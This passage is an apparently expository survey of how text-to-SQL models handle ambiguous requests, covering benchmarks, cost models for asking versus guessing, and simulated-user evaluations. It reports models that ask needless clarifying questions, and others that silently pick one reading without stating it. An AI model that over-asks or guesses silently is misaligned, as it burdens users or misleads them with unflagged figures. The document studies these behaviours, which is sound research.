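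The prompt's influence is harder to rule out, because all the percentages for returning both readings come from a single wording, the one used with the film question. It asked for consequential assumptions and told the models not to invent alternatives, so a model that treats a tie for tenth place as trivial might follow the prompt and still not mention the tie. Models might do better with a prompt that explained what to look for, and an assistant with no instruction to report alternatives would probably do worse.

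Each group also has only two scored readings and one open choice, so SpecBridge doesn't test whether a model can find every combination when a request leaves several choices open.

Another weakness of the naming rate is that it relies on a language model as judge, which can mistake restating the calculation for naming the choice. Xu and colleagues checked the judge for favouritism. Among responses that gave only one reading, it credited GPT-6 Luna with naming the choice most often, so it did not seem biased toward its own model family. This makes the comparison between models more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that an analyst reading quickly would notice the sentences the judge credited. The scores for returning both readings don't have this problem because execution match decides them.

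### A weaker version of the result on AMBROSIA

AMBROSIA can also be used to separate readings a model cannot compute from those it does not mention, because it includes a clear question for every reading. Xu and colleagues gave each model 120 of its ambiguous questions and then checked the readings that the model had missed. When given the clear version, the models could compute 49–66% of the missed readings, compared with 72–94% on SpecBridge. On the 40 vague questions per model, the range was 48–56%.

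So on AMBROSIA, in between a third and a half of the omissions, the model also failed on the clear question. Some of these failures presumably reflect real difficulties with SQL, but others may come from the reference queries. *Probing Ambiguity* describes a question about lobbies and terraces that can accommodate 500 people, for which the reference query accepts only a size of exactly 500. Execution match marks a model wrong if it includes larger rooms, even though that is the normal meaning of "accommodate". The three-request logic would count this as a failure to compute.

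The gap remains even where this problem can't arise. When a model answered every clear version of an AMBROSIA question correctly, it still returned all the readings of the ambiguous version in only 12–28% of cases. AMBROSIA's databases and questions come from a different group of researchers than SpecBridge's, so the omission is not peculiar to SpecBridge's wording or to choices about calculation. How much of the omission is due to SQL depends on the test.

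### Whether the model considered the reading it left out

Xu and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models "already hold the other interpretation" and lack only a step that shows it. A correct answer to the clear request shows that a model can write SQL to count different members when told to, but not that it would think of doing so itself. A human analyst might easily count distinct members when told to, and never think of doing so when asked for "attendees".

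A model might return only the 297 for at least three reasons. It may not have considered the second reading, it may have considered it but judged it too unlikely to mention, or it may have judged it a serious possibility and still left it out. Only the third fits the everyday meaning of "knew and did not say", but the three-request test gives the same result in all three cases.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the correct answers a question permits from those a particular model can reach when given that question. If a model can reach only one of several correct answers, it does not face the ambiguity that a better-informed observer sees. SpecBridge shows that a model can reach the second answer after the request changes. We need other evidence to determine whether the model could have reached it from the ambiguous request.

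If a model had no strong preference between two readings, asking it several times should produce both. Xu and colleagues drew five SQL-only answers for each of 55 random groups, and no model's five answers included both readings in more than 14 groups. A single Sonnet response with an explanation included both in 34. The samples therefore show a strong preference for one reading, but they don't show that the model couldn't produce the other. An instruction to look for alternatives brought out readings that repeated sampling did not.

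Models cover more readings when they are asked to state them before writing any SQL. Xu and colleagues added this step as part of a method they call Decide-then-answer, and full coverage rose from 64 to 78 of 111 ambiguous requests for Sonnet and from 47 to 62 for GPT-6 Sol. Sonnet still fell short on 33 requests and Sol on 49. Some of those failures will be SQL errors, but for the rest it is hard to argue that the model had the second reading and just did not mention it.

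Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, had found a similar pattern with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked directly for SQL, it covered every reading of 0.9% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. When it first listed the meanings in words and a larger model then wrote the SQL, coverage rose to 16.9%, so the larger model accounts for part of the gain. For 81.9% of the questions, at least one listed meaning led to a correct query, so the lists usually included a valid reading but left out at least one other.

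The results by type of choice also suggest that models do not routinely notice both readings and suppress one. Models often report cutoffs but almost never report ties, and suppression would not obviously explain that difference. A simpler explanation is that they report what the wording draws attention to. They might also notice ties but dismiss them as unimportant, which would produce the same results.

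A more direct approach is to ask a model whether a question is ambiguous, separately from asking it to answer. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did this with 1,000 general-knowledge questions and ten models, all from before 2026. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them when given the questions without being asked about ambiguity. It also labelled 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous, so although it could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, the label was weak evidence that it had recognised a particular second meaning. SpecBridge's groups would allow a more precise version of this test. The researcher could show a model the attendance request with each reading in turn, add a few unreasonable readings as a control, and ask which of them a user might mean.

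Researchers can also look inside open models. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal activations of Qwen models reading financial questions. On two of the models, the probe identified which of two kinds of ambiguity a question contained with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common kind. The activations therefore contained information about the ambiguity, but a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Wang and colleagues also compared ambiguous questions with clarified versions, but the clarified versions were longer, so the signal in that comparison may partly reflect the added text.

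Showing that a model uses an internal signal requires changing that signal and observing the effect. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) first finds a small set of neurons whose activity tracks ambiguity, then changes that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Applied to an open model on SpecBridge's groups, this method could show whether a model that leaves out the count of different members has an internal signal of the choice between counts, and whether strengthening that signal makes the second count appear. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that the model fails to report a count it can compute than a correct answer to a clear request would be. It would not explain why the model had not acted on the signal by itself, though preference training is one possible cause.

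## Deciding whether to ask, guess or return several answers

A model that can compute both average prices but returns only one has not necessarily given a bad response, because hardly anyone may want the second figure. To judge the response, a researcher has to decide how heavily to count wrong answers and interruptions.

### The cost of a wrong guess and the cost of a question

Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest reading of a request is the one the user intended. A wrong answer that the user doesn't notice costs *L*, and a clarifying question costs the user *c*. Guessing the likeliest reading then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while asking costs *c* every time. Asking is therefore cheaper when

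*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

If *L* = 10 and *c* = 2, an unnoticed error is five times as bad as an interruption. The expected loss from guessing is 3 at *p* = 0.7, so the assistant should ask, and 1 at *p* = 0.9, so it should guess. The break-even point is *p* = 0.8.

Returning both figures avoids the exchange but gives the user a second answer to read, at a cost *r*. If users recognise the figure they wanted, this costs *r* whatever the value of *p*, so it wins when *r* is smaller than both *c* and (1 − *p*)*L*. With *r* = 0.5, the average costs are:

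| Probability of the likeliest reading | Guess silently | Ask | Return both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Returning both answers is the best option until *p* passes 0.95. Above that, the guess is so likely to be right that even glancing at a second figure takes more effort than it saves.

Stating the assumption reduces the expected loss from guessing. If half the users who get the wrong figure notice the statement and ask again, each with a loss of 2, the average loss from a wrong guess falls from 10 to 6. At *p* = 0.7, the expected loss from guessing is then 1.8 plus the time to read a sentence, which is about the same as the loss from asking.

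All these values are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. Someone might ask for an average price out of curiosity or to set next year's prices, and the assistant usually can't tell which. The probability of each interpretation is also hard to estimate, because a model's tendency to choose one isn't evidence of how often people mean it. *ARCS* does assign a value to reading effort. It counts each token its simulated user reads as a tenth of a token the user writes, but that ratio is a convention, not a measurement of effort.

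The rule also assumes that the assistant gets the answer right once it knows which reading the user meant. If it writes a correct query with probability *a*, some users who reply to its question still get a wrong figure, and asking is worthwhile only if *c* < *a*(1 − *p*)*L*. An assistant that is worse at writing SQL should therefore ask less often. At *p* = 0.7 in the example, asking stops being worthwhile once *a* drops below two thirds.

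A question is worth more when the reply also settles later requests. If the same choice will come up *N* times, asking once is worthwhile when *c* < *N*(1 − *p*)*L*, so at *p* = 0.9 the assistant should ask if it expects the choice to come up three times. *ARCS* settles ties and rounding once for the whole dataset, like a user's settings, because they would otherwise make nearly every question ambiguous. Under such a convention, the models in SpecBridge would be right not to mention ties. But the model has to be told the convention, and the people who wrote BIRD's and Spider's queries followed several different ones without recording them.

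*Data-Aware Socratic Query Refinement in Database Systems* (Zhang, Kosyfaki and Zhou, 2025) builds a similar comparison into a database system. Before running a query, the software weighs the value of a clarification against the burden of the dialogue. The value includes saved waiting time, better results and avoided retries. The software counts avoided retries as a weight times the logarithm of their number, so the first few matter most. The weight is higher for business reporting than for online shopping, so the software asks sooner in business reporting. It asks at most one question, about the missing detail that it estimates will narrow the results most relative to the computing effort.

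However, the preliminary study treats waiting time as the main downside, and the software doesn't ask when a draft query looks quick to run. Both film queries are quick, so the assistant would guess between $2.00 and $1.50 no matter how important the figure was.

### Questions that cannot change the answer

If every reading gives the same answer, as the two averages do when all films have the same rental period, a wrong guess does no harm and the assistant doesn't need to ask. It can check for this by running the queries first. AIR, the method in *Probing Ambiguity*, asks only after the queries return different rows.

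Liang and colleagues object that identical results today are not enough. In their revenue example, an assistant that compares current results would merge the two readings, because both totals are $100 while the pending order has no amount. Their system, AskWise, also runs the queries on versions of the data that a correction might produce. Here it tries $0 and $50 for the missing amount:

| Reading | Pending amount is $0 | Pending amount is $50 |
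|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

AskWise could ask whether pending orders count or what the missing amount is. It asks about a choice only after finding two cells that differ in that choice alone and give different totals. The right-hand column ($150 and $100) justifies asking whether pending orders count, and the top row ($100 and $150) justifies asking for the amount. Comparing the $150 with the diagonally opposite $100 would justify neither question, because both choices change at once.

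The system stops asking questions when every remaining cell gives the same total. A user who says that only completed orders count gets $100 without anyone having to find the missing amount. A user who first says that the amount is zero also gets $100, without having to say which orders they meant. If the amount is $50, the system needs both the amount and the user's choice of orders before it can return $150.

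When all four cells are equally likely, it takes 1.5 questions on average, whichever question comes first. The order can still matter, because a manager knows whether they meant to include pending orders but may have to phone a colleague to learn the amount.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 artificial sales tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the East is among the leading regions. Each task had one choice of meaning and three decisions about duplicate records, giving 16 combinations. Each combination was the correct one once per task, which made 1,920 conversations for each way of deciding. The last column uses the illustrative costs above and excludes computing time.

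| Way of deciding | Wrong answers | Questions per conversation | Average cost at *L* = 10, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 580 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 4 | 8.0 |
| AskWise, asking as soon as a choice proves relevant | 0 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

When the assistant asked about everything, 79% of its questions were about choices that could not, on their own, have changed the answer. Under this scoring, asking about everything is much worse than guessing, even though it never leads to a wrong answer.

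AskWise replaces most of those questions by running queries, an average of 13.2 of the 16 possible per conversation. A version that first proves which question is most informative ran 13.8 queries and asked one fewer question in every 40 conversations. The change is worthwhile only if avoiding one question is worth running about 25 more queries. It surely is for a small sales table, but it may not be for a data warehouse where each query takes minutes.

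Yes-or-no tasks also make agreement easy. On 300 development tasks with full results, such as exact counts, answering immediately was right only 38% of the time. Getting every answer right took an average of 1.8 questions in the best order, and 2.9 if all doubtful records were settled before asking what the user meant.

The AmbiQT experiment gives some idea of the errors that merging readings too early could cause. Of 1,206 pairs of queries, 424 began to return different results after the value swap. Each of these 424 pairs has four combinations of reading and data, and an assistant that had merged the readings would be wrong in one of them. An assistant that kept both queries and knew their results before and after the swap needed an average of 1.5 questions for these pairs and none for the other 782.

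AskWise's perfect record depends on its candidates including the intended reading and the true state of the data. When Doubao Lite and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed readings for 155 AmbiQT questions, about 30% of the 208 reference results were missing from each model's proposals, and no rule for asking can recover a reading that was never proposed. Somebody also has to decide which corrections to the data to consider. If the assistant allowed for every conceivable error, almost any two readings could give different answers, and it would again ask about everything.

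### Answering every reading before the user replies

Xu and colleagues take a different route with Decide-then-answer, the method that raised full coverage in their tests. It works as follows:

1. One model call lists the readings of the request, writing each as a complete request with a single meaning.
2. If there is only one, a second call answers it and the process ends. Otherwise, each reading, up to a maximum of four, gets its own call.
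3. The software runs every query, drops those that fail and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, a sentence about the choice, and the other answers as alternatives.

For the film question, the reply gives the averages of the daily prices for each age rating, then says that the request doesn't specify how to average them and gives the other set of figures. A clear request takes two calls and one query, and the first step found no open choice in 86–90% of the clear SpecBridge requests. Because both revenue totals are $100 today, the third step would show the user one figure and not mention the pending order, which is the weakness that Liang and colleagues describe.

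If the user picks an alternative and continues the conversation, the software keeps the original request word for word and adds the choice as one clause. Many systems instead have a model rewrite the request as a new, self-contained question. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 363 readings. With the added clause, the models answered 80.7% correctly, about the same as for requests that were clear from the start. Two common ways of rewriting scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower. The rewritten request usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, most often a formula, an output column or a link between tables. This also matters for assistants that ask clarifying questions, because they too must combine the user's reply with the original request.

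Xu and colleagues ran a two-turn experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to compare showing several answers with asking the user. A simulated user had one reading of the question in mind. If the first reply did not include the answer for that reading, the user stated the reading in a second turn and the model tried again. The asking assistant asked the user a question whenever the first step of Decide-then-answer found an open choice. A third assistant always gave a single answer.

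On AMBROSIA, with one question in five ambiguous, Decide-then-answer needed 35.0 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking and 14.9 fewer than giving a single answer. On SpecBridge, it needed 40.8 and 22.1 fewer, respectively. It also reached the right answer on more requests than asking did, 9.1 more per 100 on AMBROSIA and 3.4 more on SpecBridge, because when the first answer is correct, there is no second attempt that could fail. It used 1.1 to 1.5 more model calls per request.

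The design made it nearly certain that showing would need fewer turns than asking. Both assistants used the same step to detect a choice, but asking then always took a turn, while showing took one only when the intended answer was missing. The count also ignored the time users spend reading extra answers, which amounts to setting *r* to zero. So the number of turns that showing saved is more informative than the fact that it saved any.

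Much of that saving seems to come from avoiding unnecessary questions. Only 20 in every 100 AMBROSIA requests were ambiguous, so asking about all of them would take 20 turns. At least 15 of the 35 turns saved must therefore come from clear requests that the first step mistook for ambiguous ones. A better detector would make asking look less wasteful. With current detectors, showing alternatives makes these mistakes less of a burden, because the user can glance at the alternatives without having to reply.

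The comparison with a single answer leaves out the worst outcome of a silent guess. The simulated user always noticed when the answer was for the wrong reading, so the penalty for a bad guess was one extra turn and never the full *L*. Many real users would have accepted the wrong figure and ended the conversation.

### When a question is still the better choice

Decide-then-answer works best when there are few readings, the queries take little compute and the user recognises the right answer. No request in the experiment had more than three scored readings.

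When a request leaves several choices open, the number of possible answers soon outgrows the number of questions. With the penalties used above, showing all eight answers to a request with three two-way choices has a penalty of 3.5 for reading time, and asking three questions has a penalty of 6. With five such choices there are 32 answers, and the penalty is 15.5 for showing them all and 10 for asking. An assistant can't list every reading of a vague phrase like "high transaction amount".

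*ARCS* proposes a compromise for these cases. The user gets a multiple-choice question for each open choice and a slider for each threshold, and the results table updates with every selection. The rationale is that people find it easier to recognise what they meant than to put it into words. Sometimes a single table can cover every reading without any question, for example by listing gross and net revenue in separate columns. *ARCS* counts such an answer as correct and as requiring no effort from the user.

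Running every reading may also take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that a vague request can trigger a search through an entire large table, so four readings could mean four such searches. An assistant also can't run every reading of a request that changes data, such as "delete the inactive customers".

The assumption that users will recognise the figure they want has the least evidence behind it, since Xu and colleagues did not test real users. If half the people who see two figures take the first, the average cost of returning both at *p* = 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 2.0, the same as asking. But someone who can't choose between two labelled figures might also be unable to answer a question about weighting, so this doesn't clearly favour asking.

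The case for asking first is stronger when the result will support an argument. A manager who sees $2.00 and $1.50 side by side can pick whichever helps their case, perhaps unintentionally. If the assistant asks before showing any figures, the manager has to choose the method on its merits. Asking may be worth an extra turn for statistics that other people will rely on, such as the growth figures in the debt dispute.

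### What database products do by default

Vendors' documentation describes a narrower range of behaviour than these experiments do. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst can return alternative questions only if the user's question is ambiguous and the software could not produce a query for it. Otherwise it answers one interpretation of the question. The documentation defines the alternatives as questions that the customer's data model can answer, so they may not cover everything the user could have meant.

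In its guide to Genie, Databricks recommends that the person setting it up define terms such as "revenue", "active customers" and "recent sales" in SQL in advance, and use written instructions only as a last resort. One person then does the work of clarifying a term once, and every later user benefits. That person can also instruct Genie to ask about any remaining ambiguities, but this may not work reliably. On the company's community forum, a user called michael365 reported that Genie only sometimes followed an instruction not to generate SQL until the user had resolved an ambiguity. A Databricks employee replied that this can happen, especially when the behaviour is defined only in plain text. One forum thread doesn't show how common the problem is.

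The data agent in Microsoft's data platform Fabric follows a fixed sequence. It picks a data source, rephrases the question "for clarity and structure", generates a query, validates it and runs it. The documented sequence includes no clarifying question, although the person who sets up the agent can add definitions and rules. Validation checks that the query is well formed and meets security and content policies, and both film queries would pass. The agent could easily guess without telling the user when it rephrases the question, because a model that turns "average rental price per day" into something more precise has to choose a meaning.

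These are descriptions of intended behaviour, and the products may do better or worse in use. Xu and colleagues also relied on documentation, using it to rebuild the single-answer and asking assistants in their experiment instead of running the products.

### Scoring the decision to ask

A test that records only whether the user ends up with the right answer would give full marks to the assistant that asked four questions every time. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole conversation instead. Their benchmark, RegretBench, covers general-knowledge questions and product searches, not SQL, but the scoring would work for databases too. The reward for a conversation is

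reward = success − cost − penalties.

Success is 1 if the assistant settles on the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. The assistant loses points in proportion to the amount of text it produces. It also loses points for asking questions that don't address a real ambiguity, asking questions after the meaning is already clear, and failing to commit to an answer in time.

Regret is the reward of a reference strategy minus the model's reward. Some requests gain more from clarification than others, so Ta and colleagues also divide each request's regret by the reference strategy's gain over the best immediate answer. A result of 0 means that the model matched the reference strategy, 1 means that it matched the best immediate answer, and anything above 1 means that it would have done better not to ask.

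| Model | Intended meaning found | Questions per conversation | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 73.2% | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout succeed equally often, but Scout asks almost twice as many questions and receives more than six times the penalties. By this measure, Scout does hardly better than if it had answered immediately. Asking few questions is not good in itself, since K2-V2 almost never asks and finds the intended meaning in only 39% of conversations.

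K2Think V2 is the extreme case, with a respectable success rate but a reward far below zero. This score exaggerates how badly it asks questions, because most of the negative reward comes from how much it writes. It asks three to four times as many questions as GPT-4.1 but loses about 40 times as much reward for its text. The penalties reflect poor questions more directly, and they average 0.48 per conversation for K2Think V2 and 0.02 for GPT-4.1.

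The ranking therefore depends on the penalty per word, just as the choice between asking and guessing depends on *c* and *L*. Ta and colleagues note that high-stakes uses may justify more confirmation than their weights allow. Regret is also measured against a reference strategy limited to the benchmark's own list of meanings and questions, so it doesn't measure how far a conversation falls short of the best possible one.

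For a database test with known readings, a researcher who sets *p*, *L*, *c* and *r* can calculate which response has the lowest average loss. In the film example at *p* = 0.7, returning both figures is best, with a loss of 0.5, so a silent guess has an average regret of 2.5 and a clarifying question has a regret of 1.5. At *p* = 0.97, the silent guess has the lowest average loss, and the question's regret rises to 1.7.

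## Testing whole conversations with a simulated user

Scoring a whole conversation requires a user who can reply to whatever the assistant asks. PRACTIQ avoids this need by using ready-made conversations, in which the model only has to write the last query. *ABISS* argues that such tests overstate performance, because the model never has to work out what is unclear or how to ask about it. Hiring people to answer thousands of questions would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a language model play the user.

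1. The researcher picks one reading of an ambiguous question and gives it to the simulated user, often with the reference query.
2. The assistant sees only the question. It can inspect the schema, run trial queries and question the simulated user.
3. The simulated user replies according to the hidden reading.
4. The assistant submits a final query, and a program checks it by execution match.

Suppose the hidden reading for the shop with two films is average price divided by average duration. The assistant looks at the `film` table and asks, "Should every film count equally, or should longer rentals count for more?" The simulated user replies that longer rentals should count for more. The assistant submits the matching query, which returns $1.50 and passes. A query that returned $2.00 would have failed.

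An assistant that always divides the averages would also pass without asking anything. *ARCS* makes this less likely by drawing 331 tasks from 101 questions and giving the same question different hidden readings. An assistant that always interprets a question the same way then fails some of the tasks.

### BIRD-Interact

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 interactive tasks, 600 in the full set and 300 in a "Lite" set with simpler databases. In some tasks, the assistant must change the data as well as read it. Expert annotators started with clear requests, then made the wording vague, left out details such as rounding, or removed definitions from each database's documentation. In one task, a museum employee asks which artifacts need urgent care and means those with the highest "Artifact Vulnerability Score". The documentation no longer defines that score, so the assistant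 has to ask which score to use and then how to calculate it.

Each task also has a follow-up question, which the simulated user asks only if the first answer passes. The benchmark has two modes, and both limit how much the assistant can do. If a task has *m* annotated ambiguities, the default limits are:

- **Conversation mode:** *m* + 3 clarifying questions, plus one chance to correct a failed query.
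- **Agent mode:** 12 + 2*m* units to spend in any order. Asking the user costs two units, and most ways of looking something up cost one or a half.

A task with four ambiguities therefore allows seven questions in conversation mode and 20 units in agent mode. The model always has access to its remaining budget.

Huo and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for four of them on the full set:

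| Model | First question, conversation | Both questions, conversation | First question, agent | Both questions, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |

GPT-5 did worst of the seven models on the first question in conversation mode and best in agent mode. To find out whether poor SQL caused its low score in conversation mode, Huo and colleagues gave it the simulated user's clarifying exchanges with o3-mini and another model. GPT-5's success rate rose significantly, so poor clarifying questions explain at least some of its failures.

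*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026. Opus answered 74.3% of first questions correctly on tasks from the Lite set and 67.1% on tasks from the full set. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the study dropped the follow-up questions and the action costs, and kept only tasks that Opus could solve when it received the main clarifications in advance. That left 171 of the 300 Lite tasks and 225 of the 600 full tasks. If the discarded tasks counted as failures, the scores would be about 42% and 25%. The 25% is below GPT-5's 29%, but GPT-5 could retry after reading feedback on a failed query, while Opus could submit only once.

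The discarded tasks also show that many requests remain difficult after the user has explained them. Opus failed on 43% of the Lite tasks and 62.5% of the full ones even with the clarifications supplied. Some failures may come from details that the clarifications left out, such as rounding. *ABISS* reports a similar problem with eight open models, which often wrote a wrong query after getting a useful reply.

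### Making an agent ask exactly *k* questions

On the 171 Lite tasks, asking the user and exploring the database raised Opus's accuracy from 22.8% to 74.3%. But on average it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 annotated ambiguities in a task. To test whether it was stopping too early, Li and colleagues told it to ask exactly 2, 4, 6 or 10 questions before answering. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with 2 questions to 88.9% with 10. The table compares those two results with results from other ways of asking on the same tasks.

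| How the agent asked | Questions per task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 questions | About 2 | 64.9% |
| As many as it chose | 2.3 | 74.3% |
| From a plan it wrote first | 3.3 | 79.5% |
| With PlanPool | 4.2 | 81.3% |
| Exactly 10 questions | 9.5 | 88.9% |

(The agent didn't always follow the instruction, so it averaged 9.5 questions when told to ask 10.)

Forcing the agent to ask questions helps because it tends to submit a query once a few replies have made it confident, even if it hasn't raised every ambiguity. Requiring a fixed number is inefficient because some tasks are more ambiguous than others. When the agent chose how many questions to ask, it asked only slightly more than two on average, but its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher than when it had to ask two every time.

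Later questions are also less useful. At *k* = 10, an average conversation had 4.8 questions about annotated ambiguities, 2.9 about details that didn't matter and 1.8 that the simulated user couldn't answer. Since the average task has only 3.6 annotated ambiguities, at least 1.2 of the 4.8 questions must have been about an ambiguity the agent had already raised. Going from two questions to ten added about 31 questions for each additional correct answer, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse for the user than 31 interruptions.

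### PlanPool

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to list its questions before it starts asking. Li and colleagues tried this, and on the Lite tasks the agent planned 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3. The plan was just text earlier in the conversation, and nothing made the agent return to it. Their remedy, PlanPool, keeps the list in separate software:

1. The agent explores the database and its documentation.
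2. It writes a list of clarifying questions, with the most important first.
3. At each step, it can ask the top question, delete one that no longer matters, add a new one or go back to the database.
4. The software accepts a final query only when the list is empty.

In another version of the museum task, the agent starts with a list of five questions. It first asks whether to rank the artifacts by the vulnerability score. The user says to use a different score, the Conservation Priority Index, so the agent deletes a question about a component of the vulnerability score. It then asks whether a column already stores the index. The user says the index has to be calculated from several ratings and the artifact's condition, so the agent adds a question about the formula, which the user provides. After confirming what "historical era" means and how to sort the list, the agent submits a query that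 passes.

Li and colleagues also built a Spider test by making several PRACTIQ-style changes to each item. The table compares PlanPool with an agent that asks as it likes:

| Tasks | Method | Correct | Correct, and asked about every ambiguity | Wrong, and missed an ambiguity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Interact Lite | Free choice | 74.3% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| | PlanPool | 81.3% | 49.1% | 8.2% | 4.2 |
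| BIRD-Interact full | Free choice | 67.1% | 31.6% | 19.1% | 2.0 |
| | PlanPool | 67.1% | 48.0% | 8.4% | 3.6 |
| Spider | Free choice | 73.4% | 58.9% | 7.1% | 1.9 |
| | PlanPool | 76.1% | 70.7% | 4.0% | 2.5 |

PlanPool clearly makes the agent ask about more of the ambiguities, but its effect on accuracy is much less consistent. On tasks from the full set, users answered 1.6 more questions per task with PlanPool but got no more correct results. The share of tasks in which the agent asked about every ambiguity and still got the answer wrong rose from 13.8% to 24.5%. Planning in the prompt alone did slightly better on the full set, with 69.8% correct and 2.9 questions per task.

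Asking about every ambiguity may still be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy. An assistant that answers correctly without asking may have soundly inferred the user's meaning from the stored data, or it may have made a lucky guess that would fail if the user had meant something else. The score can't distinguish the two when each question has only one hidden reading. *ARCS* reuses each question with several hidden readings, which would expose the lucky guesses.

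### Choosing a useful question

An agent that is willing to ask may still ask about the wrong thing. In *ABISS*, models usually noticed that a question had a problem but struggled to identify what kind, and telling them the kind improved their results considerably. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) studies two ways of finding things to ask about. A model can read the question and list whatever is unclear, or it can write ten different queries for the question and look at where they differ.

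One request in their tests is for a function that uses a vehicle's distance information to return its "completion status". After reading the request, the model asked whether the result should be a percentage, a decimal or a description. Comparing draft queries led it to ask what should happen if the total distance is zero, which matters because the calculation divides by that distance.

Liu and Erdelt compared the methods on the 1,550 annotated ambiguities in BIRD-Interact Lite, using three open models. Reading the question was generally better at finding vague wording, while comparing drafts was better at finding choices that arise while writing SQL, such as how to treat missing values. Depending on the model, reading alone found 57–63% of the ambiguities, and the two methods together found 66–72%.

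They then gave the resulting questions to agents in BIRD-Interact's agent mode. The agents could choose which to ask, within the usual budget. The table shows how often they got the first question of a task right:

| Model | No list of questions | List from reading | List from both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 16.3% | 25.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.7% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.3% | 31.3% | 32.3% |

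All the agents could ask questions even without a list, so for the first two models much of the difficulty was in finding good ones. Qwen's gain was too small to be statistically significant. Adding the second method revealed more ambiguities but made almost no difference to accuracy. Liu and Erdelt say this is because most of the extra ambiguities concerned details that often don't affect BIRD-Interact's scores, and because the combined list had about ten questions, more than the agents' budget allowed them to ask. So an assistant that detects more ambiguities also needs a way to put the important ones first.

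Their rounding results also bear on whether models consider the choices they leave out. The draft queries visibly differed on rounding in 44% of the tasks where annotators had marked it as open. When the models missed the rounding choice in those tasks, they asked nothing about rounding 87% of the time. They had evidence of a choice but apparently treated it as too minor to mention.

### How simulated users mislead

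A simulated user that has the reference query can give away the answer. Huo and colleagues tested ordinary simulators on questions that a user should refuse, such as attempts to get the correct SQL. The simulators responded improperly up to 67.4% of the time, depending on the model used. To prevent this, BIRD-Interact's own simulator uses two model calls. The first determines whether the question concerns an annotated ambiguity, concerns another reasonable detail or should be refused, and the second writes the reply. This cut the failure rate to as little as 2.7%.

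The safeguard does not stop every leak. In Li and colleagues' version, the second call still sees the full reference query, so a reply to a legitimate question can reveal more than the assistant asked for. Ten questions create more chances for such leaks than two, which may explain part of the rise to 88.9%. The same model also played both the agent and the user, and it might interpret its own wording more easily than a person would. Liu and Erdelt avoided a similar problem by having a model from a different family judge each model's questions.

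Simulated users also answer questions that few real people could. One question in Liu and Erdelt's study was whether to use a `LEFT JOIN` or an `INNER JOIN`, two ways of combining tables that differ in whether they keep rows without a match. A simulator can find the answer in the reference query, but a museum employee is unlikely to know what the question means. Test builders could have the simulator say it doesn't know whenever a question uses terms the person it represents wouldn't understand.

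A query can also pass when its formula is wrong, as the museum example shows. The simulated user supplies the whole calculation, including a number for each condition from 1 for "Excellent" to 10 for "Critical". The formula subtracts that number from ten and multiplies the result by the artifact's other ratings. An artifact in critical condition therefore scores zero and ends up at the bottom of a list that should show what needs urgent care. A curator who saw the list would probably notice, but nothing prompts the simulated user to object, and the query passes because it matches the reference.

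Real users change their minds when a result looks wrong or when a question makes them reconsider. BIRD-Interact's follow-up questions add new requests, but the meaning of the first request stays fixed. A simulator could start with one reading of the request and switch to another after seeing a result, though the test would then need a reference query for each stage.

Simulated users don't get tired either, unless the researcher adds a limit. BIRD-Interact does this by capping the budget, but it also tells the model how much remains, which real users rarely do. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave some simulated users a random limit that the assistant couldn't see. If the assistant could ask at most *B* questions, the probability that the user stopped after *b* or fewer was (*b*/*B*)^1.5. Each question was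 therefore more likely than the one before to be the last, regardless of how useful the questions were.

The scoring program can also be wrong. BIRD-Interact sometimes lists one missing idea twice, once as the user's phrase "property leverage" and once as the hidden definition of a loan-to-value ratio. A single question can settle both, but the released software gives credit for only one. When Liu and Erdelt let one question count for both, the share of hidden definitions counted as found rose from 20–30% to 72–86%, although the models asked the same questions.

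### Evidence from real people

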